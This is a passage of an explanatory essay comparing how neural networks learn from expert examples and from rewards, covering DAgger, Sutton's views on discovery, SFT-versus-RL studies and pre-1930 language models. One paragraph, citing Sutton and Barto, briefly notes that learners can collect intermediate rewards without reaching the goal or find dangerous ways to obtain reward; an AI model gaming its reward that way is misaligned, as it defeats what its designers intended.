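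They also propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network first trains on recordings of the expert. It then attempts the task itself while the program records every situation it encounters. The expert gives the right action for each one, and the network trains again on all the examples collected so far. After several rounds, the examples include the difficult situations that the network's own actions lead to.

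Suppose a single wrong action adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The total extra loss then grows roughly like u × e × T, where e is now the error rate in situations that the network itself reaches. If the expert can always recover with an extra loss of 3, the total extra loss in the 100-step example is about 3. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods when Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario.

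Compounding error shows that recordings of an expert at work can be the wrong examples to train on. It is not an argument against instruction in general, because DAgger still trains only on correct answers. DAgger requires an expert who stays available during training and knows what to do in situations that experts normally avoid. ALVINN, an early self-driving project, got around this requirement by generating artificial examples of the car far off the road, but its engineers had to know enough about driving to generate them correctly.

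In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that even plain recordings work better than the quadratic bound suggests. That bound combines a worst-case error rate per step with a worst-case effect of each error, and the two need not occur together. A network that errs at random on one step in 100 will make at least one error in 63 percent of 100-step runs, so its disagreement with the expert would soon be apparent from complete demonstrations.

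Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and there are enough demonstrations that a network fitting them all will depart from the expert in at most 1 percent of new runs. Even if it gets every step wrong in those runs, it averages 0.01 × 100 = 1 wrong step per run. With the same number of demonstrations of a 1,000-step task, the average is at most 10. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

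Foster and colleagues prove this when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network uses the same weights at every step and can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. If the expert's choices are partly random, the quadratic growth can remain unless mistakes are recoverable. After they adjusted rewards for the length of the run, the network's shortfall did not grow with length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They also prove that, without further assumptions, questioning the expert during training can't improve on this method. They accept that it probably helps in practice, and conclude that the theory's assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

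### Instruction and selection

Even the best recordings transfer only what the expert already knows. An older argument, from biology and philosophy, is that knowledge new to everyone can't begin with instruction.

The immunologist Niels Jerne raised the issue in 1955 with a theory of how the body can make antibodies that fit molecules it has never encountered. A leading explanation at the time was that the foreign molecule acts as a mould that shapes the antibody. Jerne proposed that the body already carries a great variety of antibodies, and that the foreign molecule triggers the production of more of those that happen to fit. In 1967 he suggested that learning might work similarly, with experience selecting among structures already present in the brain.

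The philosopher Karl Popper took up this contrast in the 1970s, arguing that genetic adaptation, animal learning and science all work by selection. Organisms and scientists produce tentative changes from within, and their surroundings only eliminate the ones that fail.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar case in 1960 under the name "blind variation and selective retention". He recognized that animals also use shortcuts, such as eyesight, which lets them find obstacles without bumping into them. But he held that earlier trial and error had produced these shortcuts, in the case of eyesight through evolution. A teacher's correct answer is a shortcut in the same sense, since it spares the pupil a search that someone else had to make.

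Barto and Dietterich explain that a blind trial can draw on a great deal of knowledge, as long as existing knowledge isn't enough to deduce its consequences. A chemist who tests the most promising of 50 compounds, rather than one chosen at random, is still making a blind trial.

Campbell's argument makes it plausible that someone had to search for an answer before anyone could teach it. But a pupil who is given the answers may still learn something else from them. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock addition received only sums and their answers, yet it developed a trigonometric method. Popper's claim that instruction never comes from outside is also too strong for neural networks. When the nine-weight network gave the wrong output for (1, 1), the target and the slopes determined which way each weight should move, without any alternatives being tried.

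### Silver and Sutton on experience

Silver and Sutton argue that the human data available to today's AI can't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand. They give the example that an AI trained to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect that an AI would have to do the same.

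Silver and Sutton don't think rewards based on human opinion are enough. When an expert scores a proposed action before anyone has carried it out, the learner can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling". They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. To improve a cake recipe, for example, someone should bake the cake and report how it tastes, instead of asking an expert to judge the recipe on paper.

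Expert scores still limit a network less than expert demonstrations do, because people can often recognize a good idea they wouldn't have had. A mathematician may be able to check a proof she could never have found. The limit set by scores matters most when a good idea looks bad at first, which is when people are most likely to reject it.

### Novel or good

Sutton went further in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk of May 31, 2026, for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics. He told an old joke about a reviewer who calls a work both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this is true of generative AI, meaning models that learn from many examples to produce similar text, images or video. In his view, their output is good when it follows the training data and novel when it results from random choices, but never both.

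Sutton, crediting Campbell and other earlier writers, says discovery takes three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. Generative models have variation, because a program picks their outputs partly at random. But they have no way to evaluate what they generate, so they can't keep the best of it, and a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". If a person has a model generate twenty pictures and keeps the best one, the person supplies the evaluation, and the whole process is a discovery. But Sutton thinks fully autonomous discovery requires an explicit goal that the system itself can use.

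He found some variation even in gradient descent, because a network's starting weights are random. But the weights are randomized only once, and he says networks tend to lose their ability to learn as training goes on. His group's remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives little-used units new random weights.

Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He also acknowledged in the talk that some models have been extended beyond learning from examples. The Decoder notes in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* that his criticism doesn't cover models combined with search, automatic checkers or reinforcement learning.

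Sutton's claim that novelty and quality never coincide is false even for small networks. When the clock-addition network correctly answered a withheld sum, its answer was both good and new, in the sense that no training example contained that sum. The network neither copied the answer nor produced it at random, but generalized from a rule it had learned from data. Sutton could reply that a sum is not the kind of novelty that science needs. That may be true, but he would then need to explain why learned rules can produce small novelties but not large ones.

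Sutton listed AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, Claude Code and AlphaFold among the systems he considers capable of true discovery. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected to including AlphaFold, which learned mainly from examples of measured structures. If AlphaFold's predictions count as discoveries, a system can make discoveries by learning from examples.

AlphaFold learned from measured structures both to predict structures and to estimate how reliable each prediction is. Its makers used these estimates to select predictions for further training. One could cite this in Sutton's defense, but the estimates show that a system can learn from examples to evaluate its own output. Sutton could take AlphaFold off his list, but it would still be a counterexample to his claim about learning from examples.

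### Answers that no teacher knew

The measured structures also show that a correct answer doesn't have to come from someone who could have worked it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, applies this to text in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a reply to the argument that a model trained to imitate human writing has no reason to become more capable than the writers.

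Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97. To predict the number after 8,633, a model must factor 8,633, which is harder. With very large primes, factoring is so much harder that Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to succeed.

Scientific papers contain more useful examples. Researchers report an experiment's result after observing it, but a model that has read only the method has to predict it. News reports describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. In both cases the writer supplies the target without having known it beforehand. Training therefore keeps rewarding better predictions even after the model can predict as well as any person.

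Prediction can also supply targets without text. A robot with a camera can predict the next image and compare it with what the camera records. Astral Codex Ten, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that people are predictors in the same sense, because brains predict their next sensory input. If so, every person has had a stream of correct answers since birth, without needing a teacher to supply them.

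Yudkowsky also wrote that the task of predicting text is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* replied that this compares unlike things, because predicting what one's eyes will see next also has no upper limit on difficulty, and people do it only well enough to survive. Another commenter saw no reason to think that existing designs, at a realistic size, could become such good predictors. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the inference from "trained on human text" to "no better than humans". His argument does refute that inference, but gradient descent may not find weights that predict at a superhuman level, even when the task rewards them.

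Accurate predictions also don't guarantee good actions. A model that perfectly predicts what a mediocre doctor will prescribe outputs a mediocre prescription, however much medicine it has learned. To get a better one, a program could have the model predict how the patient would respond to each of several drugs, then choose the drug with the best predicted outcome. The chess program trained on Stockfish's evaluations chooses its moves this way. Its network learned from examples alone, but the program also needs a criterion for a good outcome.

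There are also no recorded targets for actions that nobody has taken. Medical records, for example, can't show how patients respond to a drug that no one has given them. A model might predict the response correctly from chemistry and biology, but if that knowledge isn't enough, someone has to try the drug. This is a strong reason to think that a fixed set of examples is impractical for general intelligence, since an inventive learner will keep thinking of things to try that its examples don't cover. Once someone has tried an action, though, the result is another input-output pair that a network can learn from by ordinary supervised learning.

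### Checking one's own work in writing

People often write down how they evaluated something, and a model can learn from those records. For example, someone looking for a factor of 91 might try 3 and then 5, note that each leaves a remainder of 1, and then try 7 and find that 7 × 13 = 91. To predict this text well, a model has to check whether each number divides 91.

If the model then writes texts of this kind about new numbers, it can carry out all three of Sutton's steps, even if its weights came entirely from supervised learning. It proposes candidates, tests them and keeps the successful one in the text, where later passes can use it. This retention is limited, because the result is lost at the end of the text unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. Even so, this shows that a model trained only on examples can evaluate candidates when it runs.

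Compounding error is a reason to doubt how well such checking works. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that a language model drifts away from human text as it writes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explains that the model treats its own tokens as if a person had written them. If ChatGPT wrongly writes in a chess analysis that the queen was captured, it continues as if this were true, and its later moves make less and less sense.

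Another commenter replied that a person analysing a game can make the same mistake, notice it and correct it, and that ChatGPT could do this too. The first commenter had asked ChatGPT whether its moves were legal, and it almost never changed its answer. These were early versions of ChatGPT, so the exchange is poor evidence about current models. But LeCun's argument, like the calculation for the self-driving car, depends on whether the learner can recover from its mistakes. Worked reasoning that includes mistakes and their corrections gives a model examples of recovery, much as DAgger does for a self-driving car.

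### Someone has to specify rewards too

Rewards remove the need for a teacher who knows the right answer, but someone still has to decide what to reward. Sutton and Barto describe how Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. The obvious reward was the altitude gained by the end of the flight, with a penalty for touching the ground, but the glider failed to learn from it on flights of realistic length. It learned best from a reward given every second, based on how fast the surrounding air was rising and how that speed was changing. The researchers found this reward by trying several.

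Extra rewards for intermediate steps can also backfire, because the learner may collect them without ever reaching the goal. Sutton and Barto warn that learners can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to obtain reward. They add that the best reward for a learner isn't always the designer's goal. People, for instance, evolved to seek certain tastes because they can't directly sense how nutritious their food is. Seeking those tastes worked for our ancestors, but it may be harmful where sugar is cheap.

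Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would help correct the reward over time. This makes the reward easier to specify, but part of the evaluation again comes from human judgement.

The practical case for training with rewards instead of correct answers is therefore strongest when success is easier to recognize than to achieve. A simple sensor can detect a fallen pole, and a program can check a formal proof that no one knew how to write. People disagree about what would count as success for a new theory of consciousness, so it isn't clear that anyone could write down either the right reward or the right answer.

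## Does training on rewards reach further than training on examples?

Most language models now get both kinds of training, so researchers can compare what each adds to the same network. Two influential papers from 2025 seem to disagree. One found that reinforcement learning teaches general rules while supervised fine-tuning teaches memorization, and the other that reinforcement learning adds no abilities the model didn't already have. (Paper titles abbreviate the two methods to SFT and RL, or RLVR when a program checks the answers.)

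### Two updates side by side

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a network gives the answer y to the question x. Supervised learning takes an answer y* from the training data and changes the weights by

ε × the slope of log p(y* | x),

where ε is the step size. This makes the supplied answer more likely. In the basic reinforcement-learning update, the network produces an answer y itself, a checker gives it a reward r, and the weights change by

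ε × r × the slope of log p(y | x).

Suppose a network chooses among four answers, and only C is right. It gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. To keep the calculation short, treat the four scores as the network's weights. With a step size of 1, and a reward of 1 for C and 0 for the others, one training step changes the scores as follows.

| Answer | Probability before | Supervised step, target C | Reward step, network answers C | Reward step, network answers A, B or D |
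|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| B | 30% | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| C | 19% | +0.81 | +0.81 | 0 |
| D | 1% | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

The supervised step raises the probability of C from 19 to 44 percent, and so does the reward step if the network happens to answer C. Both steps use the same network and gradient method, and differ only in where the answer comes from and how much weight it gets.

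If A and C are both right, a supervised step on C still makes A less likely. A reward-training step raises both scores, on average adding 0.155 to A's and 0.059 to C's. A gains more because the network produces it more often, so reward training tends to favour correct answers that were already common.

### Why a missing answer can't earn a reward

Now suppose that only D is right. A supervised step raises its probability from 1 to 3.8 percent. Reward training can raise it only after the network answers D, which takes 100 attempts on average. If the probability of D were one in a billion, the network would almost certainly never produce it during training, so every reward would be 0 and the weights would not change. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) notes that language models likewise get little learning signal for behaviours they rarely produce.

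A common method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Wrong answers then become less likely if another answer in the group was right. But if all of them are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Even a penalty for answering A would raise the probability of D only from 1 to about 1.07 percent, while raising that of B from 30 to 43 percent.

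The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the argument that reward training can't extend a model's reasoning because it never introduces tokens outside the model's existing distribution. But these networks give every token some probability, so strictly speaking, nothing is outside that distribution. The relevant measure is how long the model would take to produce the right answer.

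That waiting time can change during training, because practice on one question also affects the answers to others. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 30 percent of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 80 percent per step, it will solve the problem about once in nine attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this difficulty a "multiplicative barrier". A model can get past it without being shown a solution if it can practise the steps on problems it sometimes solves.

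Fine-tuning on varied examples can also make later reward training more effective. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, fine-tuned models on correct solutions that used either varied or similar approaches, then trained them on rewards. Varied solutions added 16.9 percentage points to the share of problems that the model OLMo3-7B solved within eight attempts, on problem types absent from the fine-tuning data. They may have helped because the model then had both successes and failures on more questions, and GRPO needs both to learn from a question.

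### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorize?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that training on rewards does reach further. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24, and in a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets. They first fine-tuned the model on examples, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reward training, using equal amounts of computation. They then tested it on changed versions of the tasks.

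| Change from training to test | Before further training | After reward training | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacks, queens and kings count as 11, 12 and 13, not 10 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| The model answers "left" or "right", not "north" or "east" | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Cards are red, not black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Streets are in cities around the world, not New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

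The first two rows are for text-only versions of the tasks. The second row gives the share of correct steps, and the other rows give the share of tasks solved.

Reward training helped in every test and further fine-tuning hurt, but the two methods differed in more than the source of the answers. During reward training, the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Reward training improved performance under the new card rule by 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round. Reward training also failed completely without the initial fine-tuning, because the original model rambled so much that its answers couldn't be extracted and rewarded. If the initial fine-tuning went on too long, reward training couldn't restore performance under the new rule.

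Later work traced much of the memorization to the examples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) studied the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When every training example uses the same instructions, a model can fit the examples without using the instructions, and it keeps following the old rule after they change. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could generalize as well as reward training if the examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning. The worked reasoning also helped with harder problems, such as larger Sokoban grids and games with five cards. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues had trained without long worked reasoning, and that other comparisons used short training runs or weak models.

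The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reward training raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did less well, but reward training had used eight attempts per problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 138,000 solutions, as many as reward training had used, it generalized about equally well. About 98,000 of these solutions had wrong final answers, but including them helped, perhaps because they contained useful correct steps.

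Fine-tuning on the best mixture of examples did better than reward training, but 90 percent of those examples came from the model that had already been through reward training, and the rest came from a larger model. Fine-tuning can therefore pass on what reward training has found, but in this experiment it didn't replace reward training's search for solutions. The average scores may also partly reflect how the models formatted their answers. On one multiple-choice test, a model fine-tuned on one solution per problem scored 1.1 percent, far below random guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

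Solutions from a stronger model weren't always better training examples. When Hou and colleagues trained a model on one solution per problem, it generalized better from solutions written by a reward-trained version of itself than from those written by a larger model. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) similarly modified expert solutions to be closer to what the model itself would write. Fine-tuning on these could generalize better than reward training in science, mathematics and open-ended tasks.

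Hou and colleagues also prove, for a very simple transformer, that reward training learns every valid method of solving a problem, while fine-tuning learns only those common enough in its examples. However, their proof uses the exact average reward over all possible answers instead of a sample of the model's answers, so it does not account for the difficulty of finding a rare answer.

### Many attempts

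Reward training could make a model more reliable at what it can already do, teach it to combine skills it already has, or give it a new skill. We can't tell which happened from the model's score on a single attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

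They compared reward-trained models with their base models, the same models before reward training. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on new math competition problems.

| Amount of reward training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reward training nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, another reward-trained version solved 19. The base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in mathematics with images. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success, because one base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 very hard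 school-level problems examined among those it had solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of reward-trained models remain bounded by those of their base models. By contrast, when DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions from its own much stronger model, R1, the fine-tuned model beat the base model at every number of attempts.

Some of the published reversals, where the base model overtakes the reward-trained one, may be due to chance or to limits on answer length. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) re-examined nine public reward-trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one reversal passed a suitable statistical test, and it did so narrowly and no longer passed after correction for the number of tests. Base models also tend to write longer solutions, so a tight length limit cuts off more of theirs before they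 reach an answer.

With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no statistically supported loss within 128 attempts. Reversals therefore occur in some models, but they are not a general rule.

Chen Yang also found that reward training affects hard problems unevenly. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reward training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. In each of the two smaller models, the whole loss came from 33 problems that the base model sometimes solved and the reward-trained model never did. On these, the reward-trained models usually kept giving the same wrong answer.

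In a controlled experiment, Chen Yang trained copies of one small model on either rewards or reference solutions and tested them on 3,000 new problems. Training on rewards raised single-attempt accuracy by about 23 percentage points, and fine-tuning on the solutions raised it by 12. But the reward-trained models fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. The fine-tuned model never fell behind the base model and finished 24 problems ahead of it. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as what Yue and colleagues found about learning from a stronger model.

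In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 reward-trained models with their base models on physics and mathematics. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or being right more often on problems the base model could already solve. Problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Even this is a generous estimate of new ability, because a model that fails eight times may succeed on the ninth. Of 144 physics problems that only the reward-trained models solved, about five held up on closer examination.

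A few changed token choices can account for much of the improvement from reward training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model write solutions but replaced a small share of its tokens with a reward-trained model's choices. On 120 AIME problems, this hybrid solved 19.0 percent on a single attempt, compared with 19.8 percent for the reward-trained model. Within 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5 percent and the reward-trained model solved 61.4 percent.

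The evidence so far suggests that reward training mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do. This is still valuable to someone who can't check 256 answers to find the right one.

### Combining familiar skills

The evidence on combining skills is more mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models trained on mathematical problems could solve harder problems of the same kind, problems that combine two familiar methods (such as finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials), and problems that need a different approach. Reward training helped with harder problems of the same kind, but did little for combinations and almost nothing for problems that need a different approach.

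Models learn to combine skills better when they train on combinations than when they train on each skill separately. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems in which the answer to one part is needed for the next. On three-part problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 40 percent after ordinary reward training and 69 percent after training that included two-part problems. A model with 30 billion weights scored 58 and 78 percent under the same two kinds of training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combinations also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combinations.

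It isn't clear whether a model must see examples of combining skills before reward training can help. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* presents evidence that reward training can teach models to combine skills they already have. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training on chains of three to five algebra problems worked only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, even though models without those examples could solve each problem separately.

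Whether trained on rewards or examples, models can learn more than the particular combinations they practised. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reward-trained models could handle more numbers than in training and form expressions with unfamiliar structures. Some structures remained difficult, particularly those that divide the work unevenly between their parts.

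### Learning what never worked before

Showing that reward training can create an ability requires problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) introduced DELTA, a benchmark of invented families of programming problems, for this purpose. On some families, the starting model never succeeded. During reward training, rewards stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100 percent. This contradicts the claim that reward training can only make a base model more reliable at what it could already do within a realistic number of attempts.

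It doesn't contradict the formula for the update, though. If every reward had been zero, the weights wouldn't have changed. The model must have earned some reward before the breakthrough, whether from a rare success, an easier problem or a partly correct program. For instance, a checker can give partial credit for each test a program passes.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests when reward training is likely to extend what a model can do. Its experiments controlled all the training data, including the data for pretraining. When problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, reward training increased what models could solve within 128 attempts by up to 42 percent. It added nothing when pretraining had already covered the problems or when they were much too hard. Adding a training stage between pretraining and reward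 training also helped with the hardest problems.

This helps reconcile DELTA with the results on public models. If a model already solves a problem sometimes, reward training mainly makes it more reliable. If the model never solves it, reward training can't begin without some intermediate success. New abilities are most likely to develop between these extremes, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems to keep models there. The difference between sharpening an existing ability and creating a new one is also partly a matter of degree. In the ten-step example, a model only becomes more reliable at each step, but it ends up solving problems it almost never solved before.

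### Where the limit lies

The main limit in these experiments is the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve more problems after fine-tuning on R1's solutions, so neither its size nor its design was the obstacle, and gradient descent could find suitable weights. Reward training hadn't produced the same improvement because the model had to learn from its own attempts, which didn't contain the solutions it needed.

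Gradient descent still affects the result, because it determines how training on one problem changes performance on others. In Chen Yang's experiment, it made one AIME problem easy and left the model unable to solve another, initially just as hard, in 128 attempts. But both methods use gradient descent, so this effect is no reason to expect training on rewards to reach further than training on examples.

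Training on examples can take a model further when someone already has good solutions. Otherwise, training on rewards can, as long as some of the model's early attempts earn a reward. Yue and colleagues contrast language models with programs that learned Go from scratch. When such a program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even a beginner has some successes to learn from. A model trying to prove an unproved theorem may have no successes until it finds a complete proof, unless it can work up to it through easier theorems.

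## Have these systems found things that were not in their training data?

Outsiders usually can't search a language model's training text, as Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap*, so they can't check whether the model's ideas were already there. One way around this is to train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see whether it makes the discovery.

### Models that stop before Einstein

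Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this by training a model on texts up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The choice of cutoff year matters because in 1907 Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on these papers would already have the central physical idea and would mainly need to find the right equations. A cutoff of 1906 would also test whether it could find the idea.

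Researchers who want a model that doesn't use knowledge from after a certain date have to train one from scratch, because telling a modern model to ignore that knowledge doesn't reliably keep it out of the answers (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). Michael Hla trained one such model, Machina Mirabilis, on books and newspapers from before 1900, and removed references to later physics. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes it as an attempt to find out whether such a model could work out quantum mechanics. *Introducing talkie* (2026) presents a larger model, Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a third, TypewriterLM.

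Luo and colleagues compared these models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right. The GPT-1900 they list appears to be Hla's model. Qwen3-4B is a small modern model.

| Model | Text ends | Weights | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 23.9% |
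| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | about 36 trillion tokens | 77.4% | 51.6% |

As far as anyone has reported, none of the three historical models has worked out general relativity or quantum mechanics. This is very weak evidence about what larger models could do. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so there is no reason to expect it to outdo the physicists of its time. The questions are in modern English, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

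The lack of text seems to matter more than the lack of weights, since Qwen3-4B has fewer weights than TypewriterLM. The lack of text is also harder to fix, because a limited amount of old text survives. Scientific papers make up 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, although the books that make up most of the rest include some science. All three models were trained on English text, but Einstein published in German, and most of the mathematics of curved space was in German, French or Italian.

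A success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge leaks into old texts. Libraries stamp their books, editors add notes, and scanning programs insert modern phrases. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. They removed many traces of later knowledge from their own data. When they trained TypewriterLM to answer questions, they allowed only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus common words such as "the". They measured how much probability each model gave to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The historical models gave lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while the date made little difference for a modern model. That is good evidence that a cutoff mostly keeps later knowledge out, but a single leaked sentence about curved space could spoil Hassabis's test.

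The prompt can also give away much of the answer. Suppose an experimenter tells a model trained on pre-1900 text that light knocks electrons out of metal, and that brighter light releases more of them but doesn't make them faster. Replying that light may consist of particles would be a good inference, but Newton had already proposed this, and the experimenter picked this observation because it had led Einstein to his answer. A physicist in 1900 had thousands of observations to choose from and didn't know which ones mattered.

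### Orbits without a law of gravity

Another approach is to train a network on data that follow a known law, then check whether the network has found the law. Vafa, Mullainathan and two colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their network learned to accurately predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, to output the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. If it had learned Newton's law, the formula would have been

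force = G × mass of star × mass of planet / distance²,

where G is the same everywhere. Instead, the search produced wrong formulas, and different ones for different samples of solar systems. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that work for orbits, without one law behind them. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that there seems to be "a long way to go" even in basic mechanics.

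The training didn't require a law of force, though. Kepler predicted planetary positions very well decades before Newton explained them. Newton's law became necessary for other problems, such as tides and the pull of planets on one another. The study therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't prove that a network has found the underlying law, but it leaves open whether a network could find one if its training included problems that rules of thumb can't solve.

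### Can language models "jump"?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a current language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity. The argument starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it is raining, then the street is wet. Induction infers that rule from many cases of rain wetting the street. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result, such as a burst pipe to explain a wet street.

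Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity because Newton's theory left almost no errors to learn from. Its one known failure was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, about an eightieth of a degree per century, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Deduction couldn't have produced general relativity either, because it needs assumptions to start from. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive Einstein's equations if given Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein reached those assumptions by what he called a jump, when he imagined what a person falling from a roof would feel. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of such jumps because they have no sensations to draw on. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

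The point about small errors would apply to a network that learns to predict planetary positions. But a language model learns from text, and by 1907 Einstein's own work had shown that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such contradictions in the literature, much as it finds bugs in code. The AI would then have a problem to work on even if Newton's theory predicted every planet's position correctly.

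Most of the replies question whether a jump requires a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports an objection by Zheng-Xin that general relativity can be reached another way. Richard Feynman later derived the same equations, largely by deduction, from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the theory can be reached without the thought experiment of falling off a roof. But quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911, so a model with a 1911 training cutoff couldn't have taken this route without first inventing much of twentieth-century physics.

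Balani and Panda's own example is better. In 1900, Max Planck was trying to explain the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics gives every frequency of vibration the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since there is no limit to the number of high frequencies, the total energy would be infinite. Planck assumed that vibrations exchange energy only in portions of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is another constant. The average energy is then

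hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

At a frequency where hν is ten times kT, this is about 1/2,200 of the classical value, so high frequencies contribute almost nothing and the total is finite. The assumption contradicted classical physics, and Planck didn't need any bodily experience to make it.

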